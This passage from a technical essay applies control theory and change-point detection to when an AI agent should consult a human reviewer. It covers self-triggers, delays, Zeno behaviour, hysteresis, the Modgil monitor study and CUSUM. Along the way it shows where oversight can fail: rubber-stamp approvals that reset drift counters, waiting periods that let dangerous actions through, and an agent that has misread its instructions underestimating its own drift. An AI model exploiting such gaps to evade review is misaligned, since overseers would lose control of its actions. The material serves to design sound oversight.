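A trigger reduces the number of messages, but something still has to monitor the gap. In *self-triggered control*, the controller uses each measurement to calculate when it will need the next one, and nothing monitors the system in between. For the scalar example with $\sigma = 0.25$, the controller would schedule the next measurement 0.18 time units later. Similarly, an agent's reviewer could end each consultation by deciding when the next one should be, perhaps after 200 more edits to page layouts but after only 20 to the payment code.

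How well the schedule works depends on the prediction behind it. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) simulates a self-trigger that relies on how uncertain its estimate is expected to become. Because the uncertainty grows in the same way after every message, the trigger settles into a fixed period, like an ordinary timer. To do better, the schedule has to depend on the value of the last measurement. In the simulations in *Multiple Loop Self-Triggered Model Predictive Control for Network Scheduling and Control* (2015), such a self-trigger generally performed better than a timer. Its advantage grew as measurements became rarer, but it did worse than the timer when they were frequent.

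A self-trigger can't react to surprises. If the agent misunderstands the payment code on its second edit, the reviewer won't find out until the scheduled check at the twentieth. Scheduled checks are therefore better as an upper limit on the time between consultations, alongside a trigger that can fire earlier. They also protect against a broken trigger, because the reviewer receives no requests whether the trigger has failed or the agent has stayed on course.

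### How much correction a growing error needs

Controlling an error that grows by itself requires a minimum rate of communication. Suppose the error doubles every 10 minutes, and the controller has narrowed the system's position to a range one metre wide. Ten minutes later the range is two metres wide. One bit, such as whether the system is in the left or right half, cuts it back to one metre. If the controller receives less than one bit every 10 minutes on average, the range grows without limit, however good its calculations are. To shrink the range, the controller needs more than one bit every 10 minutes.

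This is the *data-rate theorem*. If the error is multiplied by $a$ at each step, a rate above $\log_2 |a|$ bits per step is necessary and sufficient for stability (*Control Capacity*, 2017). If several errors grow independently, their required rates add up, a result that *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) credits to Nair and Evans. For example, three independent errors that each double every 10 minutes require more than three bits every 10 minutes.

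The theorem constrains the number of bits, not the number of messages. An error that doubles every 10 minutes doubles six times in an hour, so one message an hour can be enough if it carries more than six bits. However, the error grows 64-fold before the correction arrives.

If an agent's misunderstanding of what the user wants grew in this way, the limit would apply to the reviewer's answers. An answer of "go ahead" or "stop" carries at most one bit, and less if it is predictable. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of its permission prompts. If the agent had no other clue about which prompts they would reject, each answer would carry about 0.19 bits on average, and offsetting each doubling of the misunderstanding would take more than five answers. One written sentence, such as "leave the user table alone and store this in the existing email field", can carry far more. An agent that rarely consults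 people therefore needs to let them write corrections, not just approve or reject.

The timing of a message can also carry information. Suppose the sensor sends a message when the error reaches exactly one centimetre, and the controller's program includes this rule. If the message arrives without delay, its arrival shows that the error is one centimetre, so the message has to supply only the direction, which takes one bit. The controller can then remove almost all of the error, so a long time may pass before the next message. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) confirms earlier findings that, with little or no delay, any average rate above zero can be enough. This is consistent with the data-rate theorem because the controller still gets the bits it needs, most of them from the timing of the messages.

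The result assumes no disturbances, an exactly known growth rate and a delay with a known maximum. As the maximum delay gets longer, it becomes harder to tell from a message's arrival time when the error reached the threshold. Khojasteh and colleagues find that once the maximum delay equals the time the error takes to double, this loss completely cancels the benefit of timing. With longer delays, the sensor has to send more bits than it would if neither timing nor delay had any effect. In their example, the error doubles every 0.139 seconds. Timing alone supplies nearly all the information needed up to a delay of 0.086 seconds, after which the required rate climbs, reaching 11.5 bits per second at 0.139 seconds.

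When a drift trigger sends a request, the reviewer knows that the work has moved a certain distance since the last consultation, whereas a request from an hourly timer shows only that an hour has passed. The absence of requests from a drift trigger also suggests that the work hasn't moved that far. But if the agent keeps working and the reviewer opens the request half an hour later, much of this information is lost, because the drift may by then be far larger than the bound.

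### When the answer comes late

Suppose the error doubles every 10 minutes and an answer takes 30. The error doubles three times during the wait, so it becomes eight times as large. To keep it within the tolerated limit, the agent has to ask when it is at an eighth of that limit. In general, with a doubling time $D$, a delay $\gamma$ and a tolerated error $E$, the agent should ask at

$$E \times 2^{-\gamma/D}$$

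The correction depends heavily on how the error grows. Here are the thresholds for an agent whose user would tolerate 64 unauthorised file changes, if the number doubles every 10 minutes and if it rises steadily by one a minute:

| Time until the answer | Ask at, if the gap doubles every 10 minutes | Ask at, if the gap grows by one file a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 files | 64 files |
| 10 minutes | 32 files | 54 files |
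| 30 minutes | 8 files | 34 files |
| 60 minutes | 1 file | 4 files |

The delay in this calculation should be the longest that the company expects, not the average. Suppose the agent asks at 32 files because answers usually take 10 minutes. If the gap doubles every 10 minutes and an answer takes 30, the gap reaches 256 files, four times what the user would tolerate. If the reviewer might be asleep, no useful threshold is low enough, so the agent has to stop and wait for an answer.

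An agent that stops completely while it waits doesn't add to the gap, so it can ask just before it reaches the bound. The lower threshold matters when the agent keeps working on other parts of the task, or when the damage can grow without it, as when an intruder is still copying files while the agent waits for permission to cut off access.

Asking earlier doesn't necessarily mean asking more often. Suppose the gap starts at one file and doubles every 10 minutes, so it reaches a bound of 64 files after an hour. The agent can ask after an hour if answers are instant, but must ask after half an hour if they take 30 minutes. In both cases the answer arrives after an hour, so the reviewer gets one request an hour.

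The late answer is worse, though, because the reviewer was asked about 8 changed files and there are 64 by the time the answer arrives. In the scheme that Khojasteh and colleagues analyse, the controller compensates by calculating how far the error has grown since the sensor sent the message. Nobody can calculate what a reviewer would have thought of the other 56 files, so the agent should treat the answer as covering only the 8 the reviewer saw and count the other 56 towards the next consultation.

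### Where the analogy fails

There is no agreed measure of how far a piece of work has drifted from its authorisation, as there is for an aircraft's distance from its course. One engineer might count changed files and another the number of customers affected, and the two measures could rank the same sessions in opposite orders. Some dangerous actions also barely change a plausible measure. A trigger that counted edited files would have missed the single command that deleted Lemkin's database. This is a reason to use a drift trigger alongside checks on single actions, so that the agent consults a human if either fires.

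A program outside the agent should calculate the gap by counting the files, tables and payments in the agent's action log, because an agent that has misread its instructions would estimate a gap close to zero. The count won't capture everything the user cares about.

Another obstacle is that nobody has an equation for how an agent's work drifts. The limit of 1/2, the inter-event time of 0.18, the threshold of one eighth and the factor of 3 over a timer all follow from assumed equations. Nowzari and colleagues write that trigger design usually starts with a controller that works under continuous measurement and a mathematical function that certifies it. An agent has no such certificate, so even if a person reviewed every action, there would be no proof that the work would end up where the user wanted.

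The equations also describe gradual movement, so the variable must cross the threshold before going far beyond it. An agent, however, can go from a gap of zero to a deleted database in one command. Checking the gap before each action helps only if the trigger can predict what the action will do, which it often can't for a command like `python script.py`.

The greatest difference from the theory is probably the human reviewer. In the theory, a measurement is accurate, so it returns the actual gap to zero, but a reviewer's approval resets the trigger's count even if the reviewer has read nothing. If the bound is 20 points and a tired reviewer approves five requests in a row without looking, the agent could be 100 points away from anything a person has considered, although the count has never gone above 20. The trigger could also keep a second count, measured from the user's original request,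 that approvals of individual steps don't reset. This count would have a higher bound and a different reviewer.

People also change their minds. A user who sees the first version of a sign-up form may realise that it should ask for less information. The gap between the agent's work and what the user wants has then grown without the agent doing anything. A trigger that monitors only the agent's actions cannot detect this, which is another reason to keep some scheduled consultations.

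*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) applies event-triggered ideas to human supervision. In the experiment, 51 people supervised a simulated group of robots that searched a region for survivors. Each person chose how widely the robots should spread out, which traded the speed of the search against the chance of detecting someone. In the model, the robots report only when their progress differs noticeably from the last report, and the supervisor intervenes only when it would improve the search. The study supports using this framework to describe supervision. But it was designed to estimate how much the supervisors trusted the robots and didn't compare event-triggered consultations with periodic ones, so it isn't evidence that a drift trigger would catch more of an agent's mistakes.

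### What still holds without the equations

Some of the conclusions hold under much weaker assumptions. If the gap keeps growing while the agent waits, the agent should ask before the gap reaches the limit, however it grows. A yes-or-no answer only divides the possibilities into two groups, so if a vague request has twenty equally likely meanings, the agent needs at least five such answers to be sure of finding the right one. A single sentence from the user might be enough.

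A company can use records of its past sessions to test whether a drift trigger works better than a timer, without knowing any equation. It could calculate the gap after each action and mark where the trigger would have fired, then mark the same number of consultations at equal intervals and compare the two sets.

The comparison should measure how much work people later had to undo, and how much of that work the agent had already done by the next consultation. It shouldn't use the trigger's own points, because a trigger that fires at 20 points will keep the score below 20. If the trigger does no better than the timer, the company should use the timer, which is simpler and doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a database table is worth.

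## Triggers that fire too often

A drift trigger fires whenever the gap reaches its bound, however soon that is after the last firing. Unlike an hourly timer, it doesn't limit how often the agent consults a human. With some well-known triggers from control engineering, the time between firings can shrink towards zero.

### Two ways for the gaps to shrink

Suppose a trigger fires half an hour after its last firing, then a quarter of an hour later, then an eighth of an hour later, and so on. These gaps add up to one hour, so the trigger fires infinitely many times before the hour is over. This is called Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must repeatedly cover half the remaining distance.

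Gaps of a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of an hour, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the trigger fires only finitely many times in any finite period. *Event-Triggered Control for Nonlinear Time-Delay Systems* (Zhang, Gharesifard and Braverman, 2022) uses nearly the same sequence to show that a system can be free of Zeno behaviour and still have no minimum inter-event time. This fault is weaker in theory but not much better in practice, because after ten hours the trigger would be firing about nine times a second. A minimum inter-event time rules out both this fault and Zeno behaviour.

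### How a small disturbance causes it

In the scalar example with $\sigma = 0.25$, the sensor sent a message every 0.18 units of time, however small $x$ became. Now add a constant disturbance $w = 0.01$ that pushes $x$ downwards:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u - w$$

If the last message reported a positive value $x_0$, the gap after a time $t$ is $(x_0 + w)(\exp t - 1)$. The trigger fires when $x$ has fallen to $0.8x_0$, which happens after

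$$t = \ln\left(1 + \frac{0.2\,x_0}{x_0 + w}\right)$$

| Last measurement of $x$ | Time until the next message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The permitted gap shrinks with $x$ but the disturbance doesn't, so near zero the disturbance alone uses up the permitted gap almost immediately. Each interval between messages is then about 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the intervals add up to a finite time. If $x$ starts at 1, the sensor has to send infinitely many messages before time 4. Making the disturbance ten times smaller delays this by only about two units of time.

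If the disturbance pushed $x$ upwards, $x$ would hover around 0.01 instead of reaching zero, and the gaps would stay long.

Borgers and Heemels (2014), in *Event-Separation Properties of Event-Triggered Control Systems*, found that several popular triggers have no guaranteed minimum time between events once the system has disturbances or noisy measurements. *On minimum inter-event times in event-triggered control* (2013) reports that an arbitrarily small disturbance is enough to remove the guarantee. Measurement noise has a similar effect. When $x$ is 0.02, the trigger in the example tolerates a gap of about 0.005, so a sensor with errors of 0.01 can set it off when $x$ hasn't moved. Scheres, Heemels and Postoyan (2022) point out that most of the literature assumes perfect measurements, although essentially all sensors are noisy.

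A delay inside the system can have the same effect without any outside disturbance. Zhang and Gharesifard (2019), in *Excluding Zeno Behaviour in Event-Triggered Time-Delay Systems by Impulsive Controls*, study a variable that responds partly to its own value 16 units of time ago:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.1\,x(t-16) - 0.2\,x(t_i)$$

$x(t_i)$ is the last measurement, and $x$ was 1 at all times before the start. The delayed term is therefore a constant downward push of 0.1 for the first 16 time units. The trigger fires when the gap between $x(t_i)$ and $x$ reaches 0.6 times $x$, so $x$ falls to 62.5% of its previous value between messages. Zhang and Gharesifard prove that this produces infinitely many messages before time 10. Adding up the times between messages shows that they accumulate at about time 5. Tabuada's proof of a minimum time between messages doesn't cover this system, because the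 delay lets $x$ reach zero in a finite time.

### The worst case for an AI agent

An AI agent cannot show true Zeno behaviour because it acts in discrete steps, and a trigger that checks each proposed action once can fire at most once per action. In the worst case, the trigger fires on every action, which is the same as the "consult on every action" policy.

An agent's trigger can fire too often for much the same reason as in the scalar example. Suppose a company lets its agent make unplanned changes up to a quarter of the number of steps left in the plan. With 40 steps left, the agent can make 10 before asking. With 3 steps left, the limit is 0.75, so every unplanned change needs a consultation, even a one-word correction. Like the disturbance, small unplanned changes keep occurring until the end of a job, so the reviewer gets the most requests near the end.

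### Floors and waiting times

The simplest remedy is an absolute floor, a minimum gap below which the trigger cannot fire. In the disturbed example, suppose the trigger fires when the gap reaches a quarter of $x$ or 0.02, whichever is larger. The shortest time between messages is then about 0.17, but the error no longer vanishes, even without the disturbance. The trigger guarantees only that $x$ ends up within 0.04 of its target without the disturbance and within 0.05 with it. Continuous measurement would bring $x$ to within 0.01 in the disturbed case.

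The fixed bound of 20 points in the sign-up form example works like a floor. It prevents a rush of requests near the end of a job, but up to 20 points of unreviewed change can remain when it ends.

Zhang and colleagues tried a floor that fades over time, so that the error can still go to zero. They prove that it can prevent Zeno behaviour if the designer chooses its parameters properly, and that $x$ still approaches its target in the long run. But a system that starts very close to its target may first move some distance away, so the scheme can lose stability in the strict sense.

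A designer can also enforce a waiting time after each firing. *Stabilization of nonlinear systems using event-triggered output feedback controllers* (2014) switches the trigger back on only after a fixed time has passed. The wait must be short enough that the old correction still helps. In the undisturbed scalar example, $x$ ends up closer to zero after any wait below $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 units. A wait of 1.5 units lets the old correction push $x$ from 1 to −2.5, and the next wait would leave $x$ even further from zero.

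*Robust Dynamic Event-Triggered Coordination With a Designable Minimum Inter-Event Time* (2019) also proposes a wait for cases where the system detects events imperfectly, but leaves open whether the system still converges. Zhang and Gharesifard compensate for the wait. If their trigger would have fired during the wait, the controller applies a sudden extra correction when it ends.

An AI agent may propose a dangerous action during the wait. The trigger in the running example sends about 12 requests a day. Suppose it can't fire for ten minutes after each request, and anything the agent proposes in those minutes goes ahead. If the requests arrive at random over an eight-hour day, the waits cover about a fifth of it. They save the reviewer two or three requests, worth about $5, but they also let through a fifth of the dangerous actions the trigger would have caught. Misses rise from 0.2 a day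 to about 0.56. With a loss of $10,000 per dangerous action and a reviewer who catches 90% of those they see, the extra misses cost about $3,200 a day.

It would be much better to hold the flagged actions until the ten minutes are over and then send them to the reviewer together. The wait would not let any dangerous action past the trigger, but it would delay flagged actions by up to ten minutes. Urgent actions, such as cutting off an intruder, would need an exemption.

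### Checking only at fixed instants

The periodic testing described earlier rules out Zeno behaviour because the minimum inter-event time is at least the time between tests. But the gap can exceed its bound between tests, and a badly chosen condition can still fire at every test.

Testing the trigger before every action an agent takes leaves nothing unchecked, but the reviewer could still get a request for every action. Testing before every tenth action limits this to one request per ten actions. That works fairly well for a drift trigger, since the nine untested actions still count towards the gap at the next test. It is unsuitable for a trigger meant to stop single commands, because nine out of ten commands would run without a check.

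### Hysteresis

Some triggers fire too often because the monitored quantity hovers around the threshold. Suppose a trigger fires when 10 of an agent's last 50 actions have failed. If the count goes from 9 to 10, back to 9 and up to 10 again, the reviewer gets two requests about one problem. *Hysteresis* prevents this by using two thresholds. The trigger might fire at 10 and reset only when the count falls below 5.

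*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) made early use of hysteresis to reduce handovers between a robot and a human. It builds on SafeDAgger, in which a robot learns a task from a supervisor who sometimes takes control. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the supervisor's. The robot hands over control when the classifier predicts too large a difference and takes it back as soon as the prediction changes, which can lead to many very short interventions.

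LazyDAgger hands control to the supervisor at the same kind of threshold but takes it back only when the difference falls below a lower one. It also stops relying on the classifier once the supervisor has control. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which presents a later method, explains that the robot can then compare its proposed action directly with the supervisor's, so errors in the classifier no longer matter.

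Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = L \times C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $L$ the time each switch takes, and $D$ the number of actions the supervisor performs, each taking one unit of time. Suppose a switch takes 30 units, because the supervisor has to put down other work and walk over to the robot. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 620 units. Two interventions of ten actions each cost only 140, although the supervisor performs 20 actions either way.

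On three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average and performed at least as well. In trials with a real robot handling fabric, it again needed 60% fewer switches and had a 60% higher success rate. Hysteresis may not explain all of the improvement, since LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions to expose the robot to more situations. The supervisor in the simulated tasks was another program, so those results don't measure human effort.

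In a simulation of fabric smoothing, LazyDAgger needed fewer switches than SafeDAgger but more supervisor actions. That trade-off is worthwhile if switching takes a long time, but not if the supervisor is already watching.

An escalation trigger with hysteresis can also miss a problem that gets worse, because it can't fire again until the quantity it monitors has dropped. If failures rise from 10 to 25 after the first consultation, the reviewer gets no second alert. A company could catch the increase by adding another trigger at a higher count, such as 20.

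### Girard's dynamic triggers

Girard (2013), in *Dynamic Triggering Mechanisms for Event-Triggered Control*, observed that the gap doesn't have to stay within its bound at every moment. For stability, it is enough that it does so on average. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the permitted error minus the actual error, both on a suitable scale. An ordinary trigger fires as soon as $m$ falls to zero. Girard adds a variable $\eta$ that works like a savings account:

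$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = -\lambda\eta + m$$

The balance $\eta$ grows while the error is well within its bound and shrinks when the error exceeds it. The term $-\lambda\eta$ makes the balance decay, so older contributions count for less. The trigger fires when $\eta + \theta m$ falls to zero. At $\theta = 0$, it fires only when the balance reaches zero. As $\theta$ increases, it tolerates less temporary excess and behaves more like an ordinary trigger.

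Girard simulated a two-variable system from 60 starting points for ten seconds each. The last column below shows the total squared error, so lower is better.

| Trigger ($\sigma = 0.1$) | Average time between messages | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.178 s | 0.55 |
| Dynamic, $\theta = 100$ | 0.424 s | 0.55 |
| Dynamic, $\theta = 1$ | 0.551 s | 0.58 |
| Dynamic, $\theta = 0$ | 0.581 s | 0.94 |

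At $\theta = 1$, the dynamic trigger sends about a third as many messages for a 5% higher cost. Lowering $\theta$ to 0 saves few further messages and raises the cost much more. Girard proves that, from the same state, the dynamic trigger never fires earlier than the ordinary one. The proof assumes no disturbances and covers only the next firing, because the two systems will be in different states afterwards.

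Chu and colleagues use an internal variable differently, as a countdown that restarts after each message and fires the trigger at zero. The system's state affects how fast the countdown runs, up to a known maximum speed. The designer can therefore choose a minimum inter-event time, within a limit set by how quickly the system can change, and this minimum holds despite disturbances.

A savings account, in which careful work earns an AI agent permission for larger departures later, is risky. A hundred harmless edits to page layouts could earn the agent an unreviewed change to the payment code. The account makes more sense for limits where the average matters, such as spending limits. An agent that normally spends $5 an hour could be allowed to spend $12 in one busy hour without consulting a human, provided the account has a maximum balance.

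### Monitors that run on the clock

Another kind of trigger accumulates evidence of trouble and fires when the total reaches a threshold. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) uses one modelled on a nerve cell, so some of the accumulated input leaks away. The total returns to zero when the controller applies a new correction. Because the input rate is limited, the total takes time to reach the threshold again, which guarantees a minimum gap between firings. If the threshold is 10 and the input never exceeds 2 a second, the gap is at least five seconds.

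Without that return to zero, a trigger can keep firing for as long as the value stays high. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) reports this problem in a monitor for coding agents. The monitor keeps scores for 18 modelled emotions and updates them after each action. It fires when the "frustration" score is 0.7 or higher. Events such as errors raise the score, which then fades towards 0.10, with the gap halving every 150 seconds.

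Modgil had earlier reported that this monitor raised an alarm almost constantly, but then found a mistake in that work. The software that replayed the agents' recorded actions had set the time between actions to zero, so the scores never faded. To test the effect of timing, Modgil replayed 20 recorded attempts to fix software bugs, each 25 to 59 actions long, with different intervals between actions. A second trigger fired only when the score rose above 0.7, and could fire again only after the score had dropped below 0.5.

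| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Median firings at or above 0.7 | Median firings on the crossing (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 (1–1) |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 (1–1) |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 (0–2) |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 (0–2) |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 (0–1) |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 (0–1) |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

When the interval was a second or less, the original monitor alarmed constantly once it had started. When the interval was 60 seconds or more, it fired only once, in one run. The agents' actions were the same in every row.

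A rough calculation explains this. The score can stay at 0.7 only if the average action adds at least as much as fades before the next one:

$$r \ge \left(1 - 2^{-\Delta t/150}\right)(0.7 - 0.1)$$

Here $r$ is the average amount added per action and $\Delta t$ is the interval in seconds. The right-hand side is 0.003 at one second, 0.027 at ten and 0.145 at sixty. In the recorded runs, the average action added between 0.015 and 0.036, far more than needed at one second and far too little at sixty. The formula puts the tipping point between 5.6 and 13.4 seconds, which is roughly right, but it placed only 8 of the 20 runs in the correct interval. Modgil attributes the other 12 to bursts of events, which an average can't capture.

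The emotions don't cause the problem, because a much simpler monitor that Modgil built has it too. This monitor adds 0.15 to a score for each error, lets the score fade with the same half-life and fires at 0.7. It fired constantly when no time passed between actions and never when they were 60 seconds or more apart. At 60 seconds it couldn't fire, because the score would reach no more than 0.62 even if the agent failed at every action.

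Modgil timed five debugging runs by a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to find out where real agents fall. The median interval was 1.53 seconds, well inside the constant-alarm range. The first version of the paper applied this result to autonomous coding in general, but the corrected version limits it to the setup Modgil measured. A companion paper found that a commercial agent running stronger models acted more slowly, and that its shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence to reach its maximum. The corrected version also no longer uses a correlation between the two monitors' tipping points as evidence, because the correlation came entirely from how often the agents made errors.

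### Counting actions instead of seconds

Modgil also tested a CUSUM, a running sum of evidence that a process has changed. It subtracted a fixed amount per action instead of fading with time, so the intervals had no effect and it fired at the same actions in every replay. The limits on denials in Claude Code and Codex have the same advantage because they count decisions rather than seconds. A trigger that is unaffected by time can still fire often, and Modgil reports 26 firings at every interval. Modgil's formula doesn't reset the sum after an alarm, so the CUSUM can keep firing while the sum is high.

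Consultations are another reason to measure the score's decay in actions rather than seconds. Suppose the simple monitor's score is 0.9 when the agent stops to ask, and the reviewer takes ten minutes to answer. After those four half-lives, the score is 0.06, so the delay has erased most of the evidence of trouble, whatever the reviewer decided. A score that decayed per action would still be 0.9, and the reviewer could choose whether to reset it. Seconds are still the right unit for harm that continues while the agent is idle.

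The crossing trigger fired 0 to 3 times per run in all of Modgil's tests, including the replays with irregular intervals. In a live run of 32 actions, it fired once, although the score was at or above 0.7 for 25 of them. Both triggers use the same score and threshold, so the improvement comes entirely from firing on the crossing. This solves only the problem of too many firings, though. At intervals of 30 seconds or more, the crossing trigger didn't fire in most runs because the score never reached 0.7.

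The crossing trigger also failed to fire when people would have stepped in. On the one run with human labels, at least two of three trained annotators agreed on nine moments for an intervention, and the crossing trigger matched none of them. Of Modgil's three other alternative triggers, only the one that fired when the score stayed high without recovering matched any. It matched two, but it fired so often that Modgil attributed both matches to chance.

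A single run is very little evidence, and the target was unreliable because the annotators' agreement on where to intervene scored only 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A better test would mark the points after which people had to undo the agent's work and check whether the trigger fired before them.

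## Detecting that an agent's behaviour has changed

An agent's work can get worse even when no single action justifies consulting a human. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an agent's actions as suspicious on a first check, then clears them on a closer one. One afternoon the share flagged rises to 20%, perhaps because the agent has misread a new instruction. The closer check still clears each action, so the reviewer gets no request.

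de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) simulated an extreme case in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, with 200 programs that approve loans. Two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy, but one had sparser credit records, so its scores were less certain. Every program passed its own equal-treatment check on every decision. The gap between the groups' approval rates still grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

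Statisticians use the term *change point* for the moment when an agent's behaviour shifts. The *detection delay* is the number of actions between the change point and the alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm at every action has no delay but is useless, so it also matters how long the monitor runs without a false alarm. The *mean time between false alarms* is the average number of actions from one alarm to the next when nothing has changed.

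### Page's running sum

Early quality-control charts in factories judged each measurement by itself. Applied to an agent, that method would raise an alarm at every suspicious action, which is one action in 20 even when the agent is behaving normally. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead, in a cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, build the sum from the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation after the change divided by its probability before. In the example, a suspicious action is 20/5 = 4 times as likely after the change, and a clean one is 80/95 = 0.84 times as likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into scores that can be added: +1.39 for a suspicious action and −0.17 for a clean one. After action $n$, the sum is

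$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{\text{probability of action } n \text{ after the change}}{\text{probability of action } n \text{ before the change}}\right)$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Starting from zero, a clean action leaves the sum at zero, because it can't go negative. A suspicious action then raises it to 1.39, two clean ones lower it to 1.04, and another suspicious one raises it to 2.43. Before the change, the sum would lose 0.09 per action on average if it could go negative. After the change, it gains

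$$I = 0.2 \times 1.39 - 0.8 \times 0.17 \approx 0.14$$

The reset to zero is essential because it prevents a long record of good behaviour from delaying the detection of a change. Without it, 1,000 normal actions would take the sum to about −94, and after a change it would take about 670 actions to climb back to zero.

After the change, the sum gains 0.14 per action, so it reaches the threshold $h$ in about $h/0.14$ actions. A threshold of $h$ also guarantees an average of at least $e^h$ actions between false alarms.

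| Threshold | Actions between false alarms, on average | Delay, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ln 1,000 = 6.9 | at least 1,000 | about 49 actions |
| ln 10,000 = 9.2 | at least 10,000 | about 66 actions |

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the lower threshold would cause at most one false alarm a day, and the higher threshold at most one every ten days. The higher threshold would take only 17 more actions to detect a change.

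Modgil found that the agent's speed doesn't affect the running sum. The last time the sum was zero is the best estimate of when the change began, so a consultation can include only the actions since then for the reviewer to check.

### The shortest possible delay

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no monitor can do much better than CUSUM when false alarms are rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, explains that he judged each method by its average delay in the worst case, over all possible change points and all possible histories before them. If a monitor must average at least $\gamma$ actions between false alarms, its worst-case delay can't be much below $\ln\gamma / I$ for large $\gamma$, and CUSUM achieves that. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recounts that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure,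 whatever average is required between false alarms. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when the sum is at zero. If a few suspicious actions have already raised the sum, the alarm comes sooner.

A company that finds a 49-action delay too long therefore can't shorten it with a better formula. It could halve the threshold, but that would cut the guaranteed average between false alarms from 1,000 actions to 32. Improving the signal would work better. If a new classifier flagged only 2% of normal actions as suspicious, and still flagged 20% after the change, $I$ would rise to 0.30 and the delay would fall to about 23 actions at the original threshold. The size of the change matters even more. With a sum designed for each case, a rise from 5% to 50% takes about 8 actions to detect, and a rise from 5% to 10% takes more than 300.

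The proofs assume that the actions are independent and that the designer knows both rates in advance. They also treat the change point as completely unknown. Shiryaev solved a version in which the designer has a prior belief about it, namely that a change is equally likely at each action, with probability $\nu$. His monitor keeps a running estimate of the odds $O_n$ that the change has already happened:

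$$O_n = \frac{O_{n-1} + \nu}{1-\nu} \times \text{likelihood ratio of action } n$$

Suppose $\nu$ is 1 in 10,000 and the current probability that the agent's behaviour has changed is 0.1%. A suspicious action raises this probability to 0.44%, while a clean one lowers it to 0.09%. Shiryaev proved that raising the alarm when the probability reaches a fixed level gives the shortest average delay of any rule with the same chance of a false alarm. If the level is 99%, at most 1% of alarms are false.

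Reviewers would find such a probability easier to interpret than a sum of 6.9, but its accuracy depends on the assumed $\nu$. Shiryaev's method, like CUSUM, can greatly reduce false alarms with a moderate increase in delay. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of the method, reducing the chance of a false alarm from 12% to 0.0006% lengthened the average delay from 7 observations to 28.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

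A company can choose the CUSUM threshold by weighing false alarms against the damage done before a true one. Let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm, $\nu$ the chance of a change at each action, and $D$ the damage per action after a change. False alarms happen at most once every $e^h$ actions on average, so they cost at most $c\,e^{-h}$ per action. A change does damage $D$ for about $h/I$ actions, which adds an average of $\nu D h/I$ per action. The total is

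$$c\,e^{-h} + \frac{\nu D h}{I}$$

Raising $h$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at $c\,e^{-h} = \nu D/I$, which gives

$$h = \ln\frac{c\,I}{\nu D}$$

A false alarm costs more than the $2 consultation in earlier examples because the reviewer has to read a stretch of work instead of one command. Ten minutes of review at $120 an hour costs $20. If a change happens once in 10,000 actions and each action after it does $5 of damage, the best threshold is about 8.6. The alarm then comes about 62 actions after the change, after about $310 of damage.

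Rough estimates are good enough here because of the logarithm. If the true damage per action were $50 instead of $5, the threshold would fall by 2.3 and the delay by about 16 actions.

The formula is cautious because it uses the guaranteed minimum for the average number of actions between false alarms, rather than the actual average. At a threshold of ln 1,000, that minimum is 1,000 actions, but the sum in this example averages around 18,000. According to the cost calculation, false alarms should happen about once in 5,600 actions. A threshold of 5.7 is enough for that and shortens the delay to about 41 actions. A company could find such a threshold by running the sum on simulated normal behaviour, provided the simulation is realistic.

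### When actions depend on one another

An agent's actions depend on earlier ones. After a failed test, for example, it edits, retries and often fails again. Its normal rate of suspicious actions also varies. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical change-detection methods often need the data before the change to follow a known or simple distribution in order to set their thresholds, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI.

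*E-detectors*, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, keep the guarantee on false alarms under much weaker assumptions. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets. Before each action, a gambler adds a fresh dollar to whatever is left from earlier bets and stakes it all on the action being suspicious. If it is, the stake is multiplied by 4, and if it isn't, by 0.84. These are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example. With $M_n$ for the gambler's money after action $n$ and $L_n$ for the multiplier,

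$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1)$$

When the chance of a suspicious action is 5%, the average multiplier is $0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 0.842 = 1$, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a lower chance, the gambler loses money on average. Either way, the gambler can't expect to have more money than they put in. If the alarm sounds when $M_n$ reaches $1,000, the gambler must have put in at least $1,000 on average by then, which takes an average of at least 1,000 actions. In general, an e-detector is any non-negative quantity whose expected value, whenever someone decides to stop, is at most the expected number of observations so far.

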